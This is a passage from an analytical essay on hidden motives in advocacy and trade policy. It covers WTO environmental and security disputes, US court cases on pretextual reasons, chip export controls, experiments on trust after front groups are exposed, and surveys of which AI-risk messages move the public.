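The panel upheld a separate American law on "dolphin safe" labels. Companies could still sell tuna without the label, and any advantage from it depended on shoppers preferring it. Mexico then agreed not to press for formal adoption of the panel's report. According to *Background on the Epic WTO Tuna Dolphin Fight*, by Public Citizen, an American consumer group critical of trade rules, the ban still ended in 1997 after a second challenge, and voluntary labelling replaced it. The group credits outrage over the 1991 ruling with launching environmental activism on trade. So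 the best-documented loss of trust in this case was in the tribunal, not in the people who had asked for the ban.

Even the label kept lawyers busy for decades. The WTO ruled against it in 2012, and in 2017 it authorised Mexico to retaliate by up to $163 million a year over the rules as they had stood in 2013. Later that year, according to USTR's *In Major Win, U.S. Rights Vindicated After Years of Litigation with Mexico*, panels found that the revised rules did not discriminate. (USTR is the office that conducts US trade policy.)

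The judges had better evidence of what officials were trying to do in the shrimp case. American shrimp trawlers had to use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape from the net. A US law, Section 609, barred shrimp imports from countries that had not shown they protected turtles comparably well. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained, and in 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that the law was a conservation measure but ruled that the United States was applying it unfairly.

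American officials turned away shrimp caught in the waters of uncertified countries, even when the boats used the same devices as American trawlers. The judges found this hard to reconcile with protecting turtles, and thought it suggested that officials cared more about getting other governments to copy the American regulations. The United States had also given fourteen countries in the wider Caribbean and western Atlantic three years to adapt, but it gave the four complainants only four months and made far less effort to pass the technology on to them. It gave countries that applied for certification no formal hearing, and gave those it refused no written reasons.

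The WTO later told the public that the United States lost because it discriminated, not because it sought to protect the environment. That distinction matters for the four-month deadline, which came from a US court in a suit brought by the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group that wanted the ban applied worldwide. The Appellate Body reasonably held the United States legally responsible for what its courts did, but anyone who didn't know about the lawsuit would have mistaken the deadline for a deliberate attempt to favour neighbouring countries.

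The United States kept the statute but rewrote the guidelines so that a country could qualify with any programme "comparable in effectiveness" to the American one, even without the devices. American officials also joined talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia. Malaysia argued that the United States had to conclude an agreement, because otherwise any country could offer to negotiate over its own standards and then impose them anyway. In the second appeal, WTO's *United States* (2001), the judges answered that requiring an agreement would give every negotiating partner a veto. They upheld the ban, which a panel had found lawful as long as the United States kept negotiating in good faith.

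Srivastava and Ahuja (2002), in *Mainstreaming environment through jurisprudence*, found that the ban had a negligible economic effect on India and that the devices did not cost much. This counts against the theory that the ban was disguised protectionism, since a rule that foreign competitors can meet cheaply does little to protect domestic shrimpers. But they also concluded that the litigation had established a right to impose environmental measures unilaterally. Even a government that believed the Americans were sincere about turtles therefore had reason to worry about who would use that right next.

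### Seals

The European Union banned most seal products in 2009, saying that its citizens had moral objections to the way hunters killed seals. Canada and Norway challenged the ban. Norway argued that the ban also had other objectives, because it exempted products from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities and from hunts to manage marine resources. The European Union replied that if it had mainly wanted to help the Inuit, it would not have banned seal products. The Appellate Body agreed that seal welfare was the principal objective and that legislators had accommodated the other interests while pursuing it.

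Canada argued that the moral concern was inconsistent, since Europeans put up with similar suffering in deer hunts and slaughterhouses. The judges answered that a government need not treat similar moral concerns in the same way. People often use this kind of inconsistency to accuse campaigners of bad faith, for instance when someone objects to a data center's use of water but not a golf course's. It's fair to ask campaigners about the inconsistency, but it doesn't prove that they are lying about their objection, because people care unevenly about similar harms.

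The European Union still lost because of the Inuit exception. To qualify, a hunt had to meet conditions about who the hunters were, why they hunted and what they did with the seals, but none about how the seals died, so an Inuit hunt could cause the same suffering that the public objected to. The conditions were also so vague that products from hunts that were really commercial might qualify. In practice, only Greenland's Inuit had benefited, and the European Union did not persuade the judges that it had made a comparable effort to help Inuit in Canada.

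In response, the European Union (2015) limited the exception to hunts that reduce the animals' pain and distress as far as the hunters' way of life allows. It also dropped the exception for managing marine resources, according to the Latvian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Seal products trade agreement to adapt the ban to WTO rules* (2015). It could have relaxed the ban for everyone instead. We would expect a legislature that objected to cruelty to tighten the exceptions, so tightening them is better evidence of sincerity than anything the European Union said in court.

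Some lawyers feared that governments would now call any protectionist rule a moral one. *Sealing the Deal*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, replies that the value must be genuinely important in the country concerned, and that the opening clause bars abuse even when the value meets that test.

The clause may exclude too many measures. Public Citizen, a critic of these rules, counted 48 attempts to use the general exceptions in the GATT and its companion treaty on services, and found that two succeeded. If that count is roughly right, losing such a case is weak evidence that a government was dishonest, because nearly all governments lose, whether sincere or not.

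### Steel, aluminium and national security

Governments have more freedom when they give national security as their reason. METI, Japan's trade ministry, lists both Article XX of the GATT and the security exceptions in Article XXI as justifications for breaking the ordinary rules. But Article XXI, unlike Article XX, has no clause about disguised restrictions. It lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another "emergency in international relations."

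In March 2018 President Trump put tariffs of 25 percent on imported steel and 10 percent on aluminium, under a law that allows tariffs to protect national security. His Commerce Department argued that imports were weakening industries the country would need in a crisis. But his defense secretary, James Mattis, had written that the military needed only about 3 percent of US production of each metal, and that he worried about the effect on allies.

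Trump gave other reasons. That March he wrote on Twitter that the tariffs would come off only if Canada and Mexico signed a new trade agreement, and in June he said they were a response to Canada's tariffs on dairy products. In 2019, after all three countries had signed the agreement, he lifted the metal tariffs on both neighbours. Lower Canadian dairy tariffs would not improve the supply of armour plate. The terms he was willing to accept are therefore fairly strong evidence that he was using the tariffs to bargain, although he may also have believed the security argument.

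Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, called the security claim an affront to Canadians who had died fighting alongside Americans. Canada would surely have retaliated whatever the justification for the tariffs, so we can't say how much the security claim worsened the dispute. But it insulted Canadians in a way that an openly commercial tariff would not have.

China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey challenged Trump's steel and aluminium tariffs at the WTO. In December 2022 the panels ruled against the United States without deciding what Trump's real motive was. They held that judges can review whether an emergency in international relations exists, and that the world's surplus of steel and aluminium was not serious enough to be one. The Biden administration rejected the rulings and insisted that only the United States could judge its own security. In January 2023 it appealed to the Appellate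 Body, which had no members left because the United States had blocked new appointments. The rulings cannot take effect while the appeal is unheard. After returning to office, Trump raised both tariffs to 50 percent for most countries in June 2025.

### Labour standards and the Seattle meeting

Governments distrusted campaigns to link trade to workers' rights, and sometimes so did the workers the campaigns were meant to help. In 1992 Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa introduced a bill to ban imports made by children under 15. Congress never passed it, but the threat frightened garment manufacturers in Bangladesh, who sold much of their output to the United States. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated that the manufacturers dismissed about 50,000 children. Follow-up visits showed that some of these children had moved into worse work, including stone breaking and prostitution.

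The bill stated its other purpose openly in its findings, which said that imports made by children should not endanger the jobs of adults in rich countries. American unions supported it partly for that reason. A Bangladeshi factory owner or parent could easily conclude that concern for the children was a pretext for protecting those jobs. It would be hard to prove them wrong from the bill alone, since a ban serves American workers equally well whether or not it provides school places for the children. In 1995 the manufacturers' association, UNICEF and the International Labour Organization agreed to move child workers into schools and pay them a small stipend. Harkin's supporters could fairly say that this agreement would not have existed without the threat of a ban, but it came too late for most of the children who had already lost their jobs.

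The same suspicion surfaced at the WTO. Its members declared in 1996 that they rejected the use of labour standards for protectionist purposes. When ministers met in Seattle in late 1999 to launch a new round of trade talks, the United States proposed a working group on trade and labour. President Clinton then told a Seattle newspaper that he would eventually favour enforcing labour standards with sanctions. Many delegates from developing countries had suspected that the working group was only a first step, and they took his remark as confirmation. Egypt's trade minister, Youssef Boutros-Ghali, asked why rich countries had started to worry about poor countries' workers just when those workers had become competitive.

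Campaigners could fairly reply that the main international federation of trade unions wanted a clause covering only basic rights, such as the freedom to form a union and a ban on forced labour. It did not ask for a global minimum wage, so poor countries would have kept their advantage of lower wages. Many of its member unions were in developing countries, and South Africa's largest federation supported the clause. A union organiser in a poor country might want such a clause because her employer could threaten to move to another poor country where unions were illegal.

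Still, leading Indian unions opposed it, and they are very unlikely to have been protecting American jobs. The campaigners were also joined in Seattle by American steelworkers, who marched for workers' rights but also wanted protection from foreign steel. A delegate who couldn't tell the two groups apart had reason to discount both. Distrust spreads the same way in the county example.

Labour clauses were one of several reasons the talks collapsed. Governments were also divided over farm subsidies, and many poorer countries were angry that a small group was negotiating without them. The WTO still has no labour clauses, although the United States has put them in smaller agreements. Under the 2020 agreement with Mexico and Canada, the United States can act against a single factory that denies workers their rights. It used this power in 2021 over a General Motors plant in Silao, Mexico, where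 workers then voted out an old union contract and elected an independent union. Everyone involved knew that American car workers gain when Mexican wages rise.

### Two American cases that turned on documents

Trade judges mostly have to infer a measure's purpose from its design, while American courts can sometimes read the drafts and emails behind a policy. In 2004 the school board of Dover, Pennsylvania, required biology teachers to tell pupils about "intelligent design," the idea that life is too complex to have evolved without a designer. The board said it wanted to improve science teaching, but parents sued in *Kitzmiller v. Dover*, arguing that the real purpose was religious, which would make the policy unconstitutional.

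The recommended textbook was the parents' best evidence. Early drafts had discussed "creation," but after the Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that public schools could not teach creationism, the editors replaced the word throughout, once leaving the half-changed phrase "cdesign proponentsists." Witnesses also recalled board members talking about religion at meetings, and two members had given misleading testimony about money raised in a church to buy the books. Judge John Jones struck the policy down in December 2005 and wrote that board members had lied to disguise its purpose. The month before his ruling, voters who had heard the testimony replaced all eight members standing for re-election, though some may have objected to the policy itself or to the cost of defending it.

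*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) more closely resembles the situation of a campaign that has several reasons for a policy. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal records showed that he had wanted the question long before the Justice Department asked for it, and that his staff had looked for an agency willing to make the request.

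Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials may have unstated reasons alongside a stated one, but that Ross's stated reason "seems to have been contrived." This is much like the distinction between selective emphasis and instrumental advocacy. The Court also held that the Constitution allowed a citizenship question and that the evidence could support Ross's choice to ask one, so he might have won if he had given a reason he held. The Court sent the decision back to him, time ran short, and the census went ahead without the question.

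### Chip export controls

The United States has used national security to justify limits on exports as well as imports. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chipmaking equipment and of advanced computer chips, which companies use to train AI systems. It gave mainly military reasons, saying that China could use the chips to design weapons, including nuclear ones, and to speed up battlefield decisions. It also mentioned surveillance and other human rights abuses.

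Officials had already described wider aims. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said in 2021 that the United States should work with Europe if it wanted to slow China's rate of innovation. Three weeks before the new rules, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and the country needed "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. But in 2023 Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, said such measures were not meant to hold back China's economic and technological modernisation.

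Some people outside government who supported US chip export controls had their own reasons for wanting a lead over China in AI. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued publicly that the controls could keep democracies ahead of China in powerful AI. His company competes with Chinese ones and would benefit from the controls.

None of these people hid their views, so this is not a clear case of instrumental advocacy. The same rule also mostly serves both the military and economic aims, because a chip that can train a model for a hospital can train one for an air force. From the start, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance, and in December 2022 China filed a complaint at the WTO. The United States replied, as it had in the steel dispute, that the WTO was not the right place to settle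 questions of national security.

The aims diverged in 2025. In August the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell a weaker model to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of a much stronger one for 25 percent. Paying the US Treasury doesn't make a chip less useful to an army. A supporter of the sales could answer that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had made much the same argument in July, when he talked of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

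The *Financial Times* reported the next month that Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the weaker chip, partly because officials found Lutnick's remarks insulting. But the regulators had also questioned whether the chip was secure, and China wanted customers for its own chipmakers, so they might have discouraged the purchases even if he had said nothing.

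## Experiments on trust after a hidden motive is revealed

Nobody measured how much California's voters trusted other petitioners after learning who was behind Proposition 188. In an experiment, researchers can randomly choose who learns about a hidden sponsor, then ask everyone the same questions about trust.

Walker and Le (2022), in *Poisoning the Well*, examined whether people who learn that one advocacy group was a front then trust other groups less, which is the question that matters most to a campaign's allies. Sociologists generally hold that people trust advocacy organisations to speak authentically for those they represent, and Walker and Le conclude that astroturfing, or faking grassroots support, harms that trust. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Inauthentic Authenticity*, retell the story that Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas coined the term in 1985, when he received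 a flood of letters opposing a tax on alcohol and said he could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass.

This is the most direct evidence that distrust spills over as the models of credibility predict. Other experiments help show how large such losses of trust might be and what causes them.

### From concealment to exposure

In *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007) took 204 American students through front-group campaigns and their exposure over four weeks. They used three real groups whose names suggested the opposite of their aims. For instance, the National Wetlands Coalition, whose sponsors included Exxon-Mobil, opposed federal limits on building in wetlands.

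In the first week, the students gave their opinions on three issues, and the researchers assigned each student to one on which he or she favoured government action. The students then rated the front group active on that issue and one of its sponsors, without learning that the two were connected. In the second week, some students read a general warning about front groups, while the rest read an unrelated article about swearing in politics. In the third week, everyone read a press release from the front group. In the fourth, they read a news-style story that exposed the group and named the sponsor.

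| Average rating (1 to 7) | At the start | After the press release | After exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action, all students | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Support, students with no warning | 5.51 | 5.13 | 5.27 |
| Support, students with a warning | 5.62 | 5.45 | 5.70 |
| Credibility of the front group | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Credibility of the sponsor | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

The press release made the front group more credible, but a single news story exposing the group left it less credible than at the start. The group's net loss was substantial, at about two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the students' first ratings varied). The sponsor's loss was also substantial, at about half a standard deviation.

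Pfau and colleagues conclude that exposure completely cancelled the campaign's influence on opinion, which is roughly true of the average for all students, including those who had read a warning. But among the 88 who had not read one, support for government action fell by 0.38 points and recovered by only 0.14 after exposure. On these figures, a front group could lose its reputation and still keep more than half of the change in opinion it wanted.

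This pattern could be partly a result of how the researchers chose the issues. They picked ones on which the students' first answers were favourable, and people who give a favourable answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even without reading a press release in between. All the students read the press release, so we can't tell how much of the fall was persuasion. The credibility ratings don't have this problem, because the researchers didn't choose students for their opinion of the front group.

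Like the voters in California, the students learned several things at once from the story: who the sponsor was, that the group had misled them, and that it opposed what its name suggested it supported. Charles Cho and colleagues (2011) came closer to isolating the effect of the sponsor's name. According to DeSmog's *The Science of Astroturfing*, they built websites about global warming and tested them on more than 200 undergraduates. Some sites resembled those of corporate front groups, and others resembled those of real grassroots groups. Students who used the front-group sites became less certain about the causes of global warming, and about humans' part in it, than students who used the grassroots sites. They also trusted the sites less, but the sites influenced them anyway. Naming the funder made no significant difference.

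The two kinds of site in the study argued for opposite conclusions, so the gap in certainty shows only that the arguments influenced people. It doesn't show that front groups work, though people often cite the study as proof that they do. To find out whether hiding the sponsor helped, we would have to compare the same argument from a front group and from its sponsor.

An experiment published by LSE (2018) came closer to doing that. It varied both the arguments about a proposed trade agreement between the United States and the European Union and who made them. The arguments changed respondents' opinions regardless of who made them, even after accounting for how much respondents trusted the source. The researcher acknowledged that some respondents may have overlooked who was speaking.

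If naming a sponsor changes little but a story about deception does a lot of damage, perhaps people mainly punish the deception. In that case, a group that was open about its backers would lose less trust than it feared. But a study with a couple of hundred students can easily miss a modest effect, and some sponsors' names do seem to matter. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (2017) asked people to judge research partnerships with different members.

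*Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* found in two experiments that openly including Kellogg's, the cereal company, made a partnership seem less fair and its research less legitimate. Including the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning charity, had the opposite effect. If people see an AI risk group as more like the charity, it might lose less trust by disclosing its role in a water campaign than a data center company would.

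### Hidden and open versions of the same alliance

A campaign deciding whether to hide its role needs to know how people would react to both an open alliance and an exposed front group. Lock and Seele (2017) compared the two in *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity*. They based their test on a Swiss referendum about executive pay. Before the vote, a public relations agency working for the country's main business lobby had advertised jobs paying students in Zurich to pose as critical citizens online and argue against the proposal. The lobby denied any involvement.

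The researchers moved the story to an invented country and randomly gave German business students one of two versions. One described the fake commenters, and the other described a pro-business student association openly allying with the business lobby. After the researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the text or answered carelessly, 82 responses remained.

On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.82 for the organisation that used fake commenters and 3.58 for the one with open allies. The difference is large, at about 0.8 standard deviations. Participants also rated the fake campaign as less authentic (3.30 versus 3.74), though a gap of that size could more easily be due to chance.

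Even with open allies, the business lobby scored only 3.58, which is below the middle of the scale. Lock and Seele suggest that earlier fake campaigns may have made people suspicious of real ones. In both versions of the story, students who thought fake campaigns were common tended to trust the organisation less. But a generally distrustful student might well give both answers, and nobody measured trust in a world without fake campaigns. The score may also have been low because the students distrusted any business lobby that defended large bonuses.

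Everyone who read about the fake campaign knew that it was fake, so the experiment supports the assumption that exposure harms a campaign but doesn't measure how likely exposure is.

### What open advocacy costs

Being candid could also reduce trust, if people think less of anyone who takes sides. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested this on 1,235 Americans. Each participant read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts attributed to him. The posts ranged from reporting a research finding to calling for a particular policy.

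The scientist's credibility was about equally high in five of the six versions, including the one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal power plants. It fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants. The participants may have disliked nuclear power, or thought it an odd thing for a climate scientist to want. Either way, his credibility depended more on which policy he advocated than on whether he advocated one. Trust in climate scientists as a whole did not differ significantly between the versions. A single post is a mild test, though, and people might react differently to a scientist who campaigned every week.

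Clark, Isch and colleagues (2023) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Politicization Undermines Trust in Institutions, Even Among the Ideologically Aligned Public*, which reports six studies with 5,925 American adults. In the first study, 621 people each rated some of 40 institutions and professions on how much political values affected their work and how trustworthy they were. Those that seemed more political tended to be trusted less, with a correlation of −0.76, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

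Two animal charities on the list illustrate the pattern. On six-point scales, PETA, known for confrontational campaigns, scored 4.29 for politics and 2.83 for trust. The ASPCA, better known for rescuing animals, scored 2.85 for politics and 4.17 for trust. The two charities differ in other ways, so such ratings can't show that politics caused the distrust.

The researchers invented an association of park rangers because people saw rangers as trustworthy and apolitical. Some participants read that it had endorsed Joe Biden for president, some that it had endorsed Donald Trump, and others read about no endorsement. Either endorsement sharply reduced trust in the association and willingness to follow its advice. Even supporters of the endorsed candidate reacted badly on average, though less so than his opponents.

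The endorsements also reduced trust in rangers who had nothing to do with the association. They explained 29 to 34 percent of the variation in people's ratings of the association, and 6 to 13 percent of the variation in ratings of rangers in general. By a rough conversion, trust in rangers in general fell between a third and three-fifths as much as trust in the association. The county example assumed that each ally would lose half as much as the exposed group, so that guess was at least plausible. But people whose own candidate the association had endorsed did not trust other rangers significantly less.

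Participants also voted on which of three organisations should receive a $100 donation. The share choosing the rangers' association fell from 48 percent without an endorsement to 35 percent after it endorsed Biden. The drop appeared to be larger after it endorsed Trump, but the three percentages reported for that condition add up to more than 100, so at least one must be wrong.

In another experiment, a fictional society of economics professors invited a former Democratic or Republican governor to speak, then publicly discussed how that party's values should shape its research. People trusted both the society and economists in general less. In a further version, the society invited a speaker who promoted political neutrality and discussed projects to keep politics out of research. People then saw it as less political but didn't trust it any more than before. This suggests that a group can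 lose trust faster than it can win it back, although the experiment tested a precaution rather than an apology after a scandal.

Floyd Zhang's 2023 experiment used the science journal *Nature*'s real endorsement of Biden in 2020. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted the journal less, were less willing to get information about COVID-19 from it, and trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters hardly changed their views. The finding that people punish even their own side may therefore depend on the institution, perhaps because readers already expect a journal to have political opinions, while few people expect them from park rangers.

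Nobody in these experiments hid anything, so candour does not guarantee trust. The results are a warning for a group whose influence depends on seeming neutral, such as a research institute that advises both parties on AI. They are less of a warning for a group that campaigns openly, because people already know it takes sides. Kotcher's results also suggest that endorsing a policy is safer than endorsing a candidate.

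### Do substitute reasons win people over?

All this matters to a campaign only if its substitute reason attracts support. Climate campaigners have long hoped to win over people who doubt climate change by talking about the other benefits of cutting emissions, such as new jobs or cleaner air, which researchers call co-benefits.

Paul Bain and colleagues (2016) surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries. People who expected action on climate change to bring economic and scientific progress, or a more caring society, were more willing to act on it themselves and to support political action. Expecting these benefits predicted willingness to act about as strongly as believing climate change was important. The pattern was similar among people unconvinced about climate change, which is encouraging for campaigners who can offer a second reason to act.

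But the survey did not show that telling people about co-benefits would change their minds. People who already like a policy tend to believe good things about it, so support for climate action could lead to belief in its co-benefits rather than the other way round. Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath (2016) ran experiments that randomly assigned people to read different justifications for climate policy. Emphasising economic benefits, health or stronger communities did not make people noticeably more supportive than emphasising the risks of climate change. They concluded that campaigners might as well keep climate risk as their main argument.

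The experiments are the better evidence on causation. They suggest that a campaign could risk hiding its real reason and gain almost nothing. However, people had been hearing about both climate change and green jobs for years, which may be why one more paragraph changed their views so little. The result might be different for a less familiar policy, and surveys that test arguments about AI address this more directly. Residents near a proposed data center also don't need an outside group to persuade them to care about their wells. The group would be keeping quiet about its real reason to avoid putting them off, and Bernauer and McGrath did not test whether that works.

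### A first step that reduced opposition

A campaign may also back a modest policy because it expects the policy to lead to a stronger one. Supporters of mandatory labels on genetically modified food mostly said shoppers had a right to know what they were eating. Some also hoped the labels would drive the food off the market. Joseph Mercola, a seller of alternative health products who helped fund a 2012 labelling campaign in California, wrote publicly that he wanted a ban and that labels were the most efficient way to get one. But a voter who had heard only the right-to-know argument could easily have missed this.

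Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food took effect in July 2016. By the end of the month a federal law had overridden it, but some companies had already changed their packaging. Using surveys, Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk (2018) found that after the labels appeared, opposition to genetically modified food fell by about 19 percent in Vermont relative to the rest of the United States.

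Many food companies and some scientists had feared the opposite. The labels did not have the effect Mercola wanted, possibly because people worry less about a risk when they feel able to avoid it.

This was a natural experiment, in which a real event rather than a researcher determined who saw the labels. The comparison depends on the assumption that attitudes in Vermont would otherwise have followed the national trend. Years of local argument over the law might also have changed people's minds. Some large companies also put the labels on food sold in other states, which would make the measured difference too small if labels do reassure people.

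The study didn't measure trust in the campaigners, but it exposes a weakness in some plans that rely on a hidden motive. A group might back a one-year pause on data centers in the hope that residents will go on to demand limits on AI itself. The residents might instead conclude that the county has dealt with the problem, and a group that never mentioned AI will have given them no reason to think otherwise.

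### Reactions that researchers have not measured

There is little research on front groups. Alloing and colleagues searched for academic articles on astroturfing published up to mid-2022 and found 2,120 that used the word in their titles, abstracts or keywords, but only 41 that were wholly about it. Their 2026 article proposes a new way to classify astroturfing campaigns and reports no new experiment.

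Most of the hidden sponsors in the experiments were companies with money at stake, but political parties hide behind other groups too. *Online political adverts* (Stafford, 2024) cites journalists' reports that apparently non-partisan groups with close links to parties, including the Fair Tax Campaign, promoted partisan messages in Britain's 2019 election. An AI risk group isn't much like a company or a party. People might forgive it because it was trying to prevent a disaster and had nothing to sell, or they might judge it more harshly because they expect charities to be more honest than oil companies.

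The stated reason in these experiments was usually false or misleading as well. A wetlands coalition that opposes protecting wetlands is much more like Proposition 188 than like a group that gives a county accurate figures about its wells. None of the experiments included a group that was found to have a different private motive but had its facts right and backed a policy that did what it promised. That is the central case of instrumental advocacy, so applying these results to it involves some guesswork.

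The students in the front-group study gave their last ratings right after reading the exposure story. In PR Watch's *Tracking the Front Group "Boomerang"*, Michael Pfau acknowledged that the study could not predict how long the bad impressions would last or whether they would affect what people bought. He also suspected that companies keep using front groups because the news media rarely expose them. His team's paper notes that people read more attentively in an experiment than they normally would, and many voters would never finish such a story. But a county official who had relied on the group's advice would probably read every word and remember it at the next hearing, so the students' reactions are a poor guide to the official's.

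Researchers could fill much of this gap fairly cheaply. They could describe a group that opposes a data center and gives accurate figures about water. Some participants would read that the group openly mentioned its fears about AI, others would read that a reporter discovered those fears later, and a third set would read nothing about its motives. Everyone would then rate the group, a local residents' association and AI risk groups in general, and again six months later. If some participants were county officials, researchers would learn much more about the trust that campaigns depend on.

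## Surveys of which arguments about AI move the public

Climate campaigners gained little by changing their argument, but AI risk campaigns have a particular reason to try, because many people already accept their main argument and do nothing about it. In an October 2025 Yahoo News survey of 1,770 American adults, run by YouGov, 53 percent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports this result and points out that people put the thought aside, go to work and use AI.

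*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) offers three psychological explanations. People push away reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI rapidly improving itself sounds unrealistic. They also find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these effects apply to AI. The 1983 television film *The Day After* did change opinion about nuclear war, which looks like a counterexample, but the researchers reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

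They advise starting with harms that people already worry about. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now promote AI safety. In June 2025 the foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that 60 percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs.

### Eighteen messages

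That October, Trippenbach and colleagues ran a message test, a survey to find which arguments most move people to agree or act. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They asked 1,063 people across the United States which messages would make them most likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

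Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they picked the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random from the 18. Researchers call this maximum difference scaling, or best-worst scoring. Unlike ratings out of ten, it prevents people from scoring every message highly. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. If people had picked one as best 1,000 times and as worst 650 times, a simple score would be (1,000 − 650) / 3,500, or plus 10 percent. A message that people picked as best and worst equally often would score zero.

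On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk did worst. The paper's abstract says existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics." That is slightly too strong, because it ranked last or second to last in most groups but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

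Scores like these only compare messages with one another, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had strongly moved people. The choice of themes matters too, and this list left out the environment, which has brought many people to hearings about data centers. Wording can also lower a theme's score. Mental health did badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, while its other two messages averaged about zero.

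A message that half the public loves and half hates can also get the same score as one that everybody is indifferent to. That is a drawback for a campaign that needs a few thousand committed volunteers more than mild approval. The researchers note that warnings of mortal danger moved people in AI safety to act. They infer that such people are unusual, which is probably right, but unusual people can still form a movement.

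Focus groups complicate the top result, because people in them cared a great deal about jobs but rarely thought of politics as the remedy. They often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

### From chatbots to catastrophe

A campaign to prevent extinction benefits from a popular argument about jobs only if the argument leads to policies that also make extinction less likely. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that public concern about other harms can do this. Their main example is the reaction to young people who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. To prevent such deaths, lawmakers might require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits, accept legal liability for harm and protect whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. The researchers call the pressure for such laws "policy demand" and compare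 it to the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy, though they say the comparison is not a prediction.

They also give reasons why the plan might fail. Legislators could stop at age restrictions, parental controls or symbolic bans, which would calm the public without giving regulators wider powers. Something like this may have happened in Vermont, where opposition to genetically modified food fell after labels appeared. Companies could also fight back by calling the concern a moral panic. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues give another reason for caution in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). They ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and concluded that politicizing AI makes people less likely to mobilise.

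Even a strong child safety law might do little to prevent a catastrophe. Testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm won't show whether it could help someone make a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when nothing indicates that it is being monitored. The law would create an agency, auditors and routine inspections, but campaigners would still have to persuade someone to inspect for these other dangers, and raising them for the first time at that point would be awkward.

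### A public plan that parents may never read

The paper describing this strategy is public, and the Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind it, summarises it on its website in *From catastrophic to concrete*. But a parent who signs a petition about chatbots is unlikely to have read either, just as few voters would have read the forum post about slipping an AI clause into a county ban.

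Of the five ways to back a data center ban, the strategy is closest to selective emphasis or instrumental advocacy. Which one it is depends on whether the campaigners really care about children's safety and will talk about extinction when asked. The paper recommends linking everyday harms to wider regulation, but does not address whether to tell people about the larger fear behind the campaign.

Trippenbach and colleagues' list of failures offers a way to tell a campaign's stated reasons from its real ones. They count age restrictions on chatbots as a shallow result, but an age limit might be exactly what many parents want. A group that had campaigned on child safety and then dismissed such a limit would be in the same position as a group that objected to a data center over water and kept opposing it after the developer fixed the problem.

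One passage comes closer to recommending deception. The researchers explain that after hearing about a vivid case, such as the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, people tend to think such deaths are more common than they may be. The researchers still consider these stories useful for raising public concern, "regardless of how common they may be." A campaign that told Raine's story to make parents overestimate the danger would be misleading them, even though the story is true. It could avoid this by saying how many cases are known.

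### Other tests, other winners

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, published a larger test in March 2026, a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and said how willing they were to act. On the lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores are relative, so 100 does not mean that everyone was willing to act. Extinction again scored poorly, but job loss did not score highest. That fits the American focus groups, where people worried about their jobs without seeing them as a political matter.

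In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab openly said the research was for AI safety campaigners and their funders. It promised them evidence they could use immediately and offered to advise at least two major advocacy groups. It also warned that messages that work in a controlled test may not work outside it.

Neither result shows that a campaign has to avoid mentioning extinction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms such as discrimination, or about AI's benefits. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about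 present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout. A group that mentions both therefore probably won't distract people from the harms they already care about. The experiments did not test whether people would be less willing to join a group that talks about extinction.

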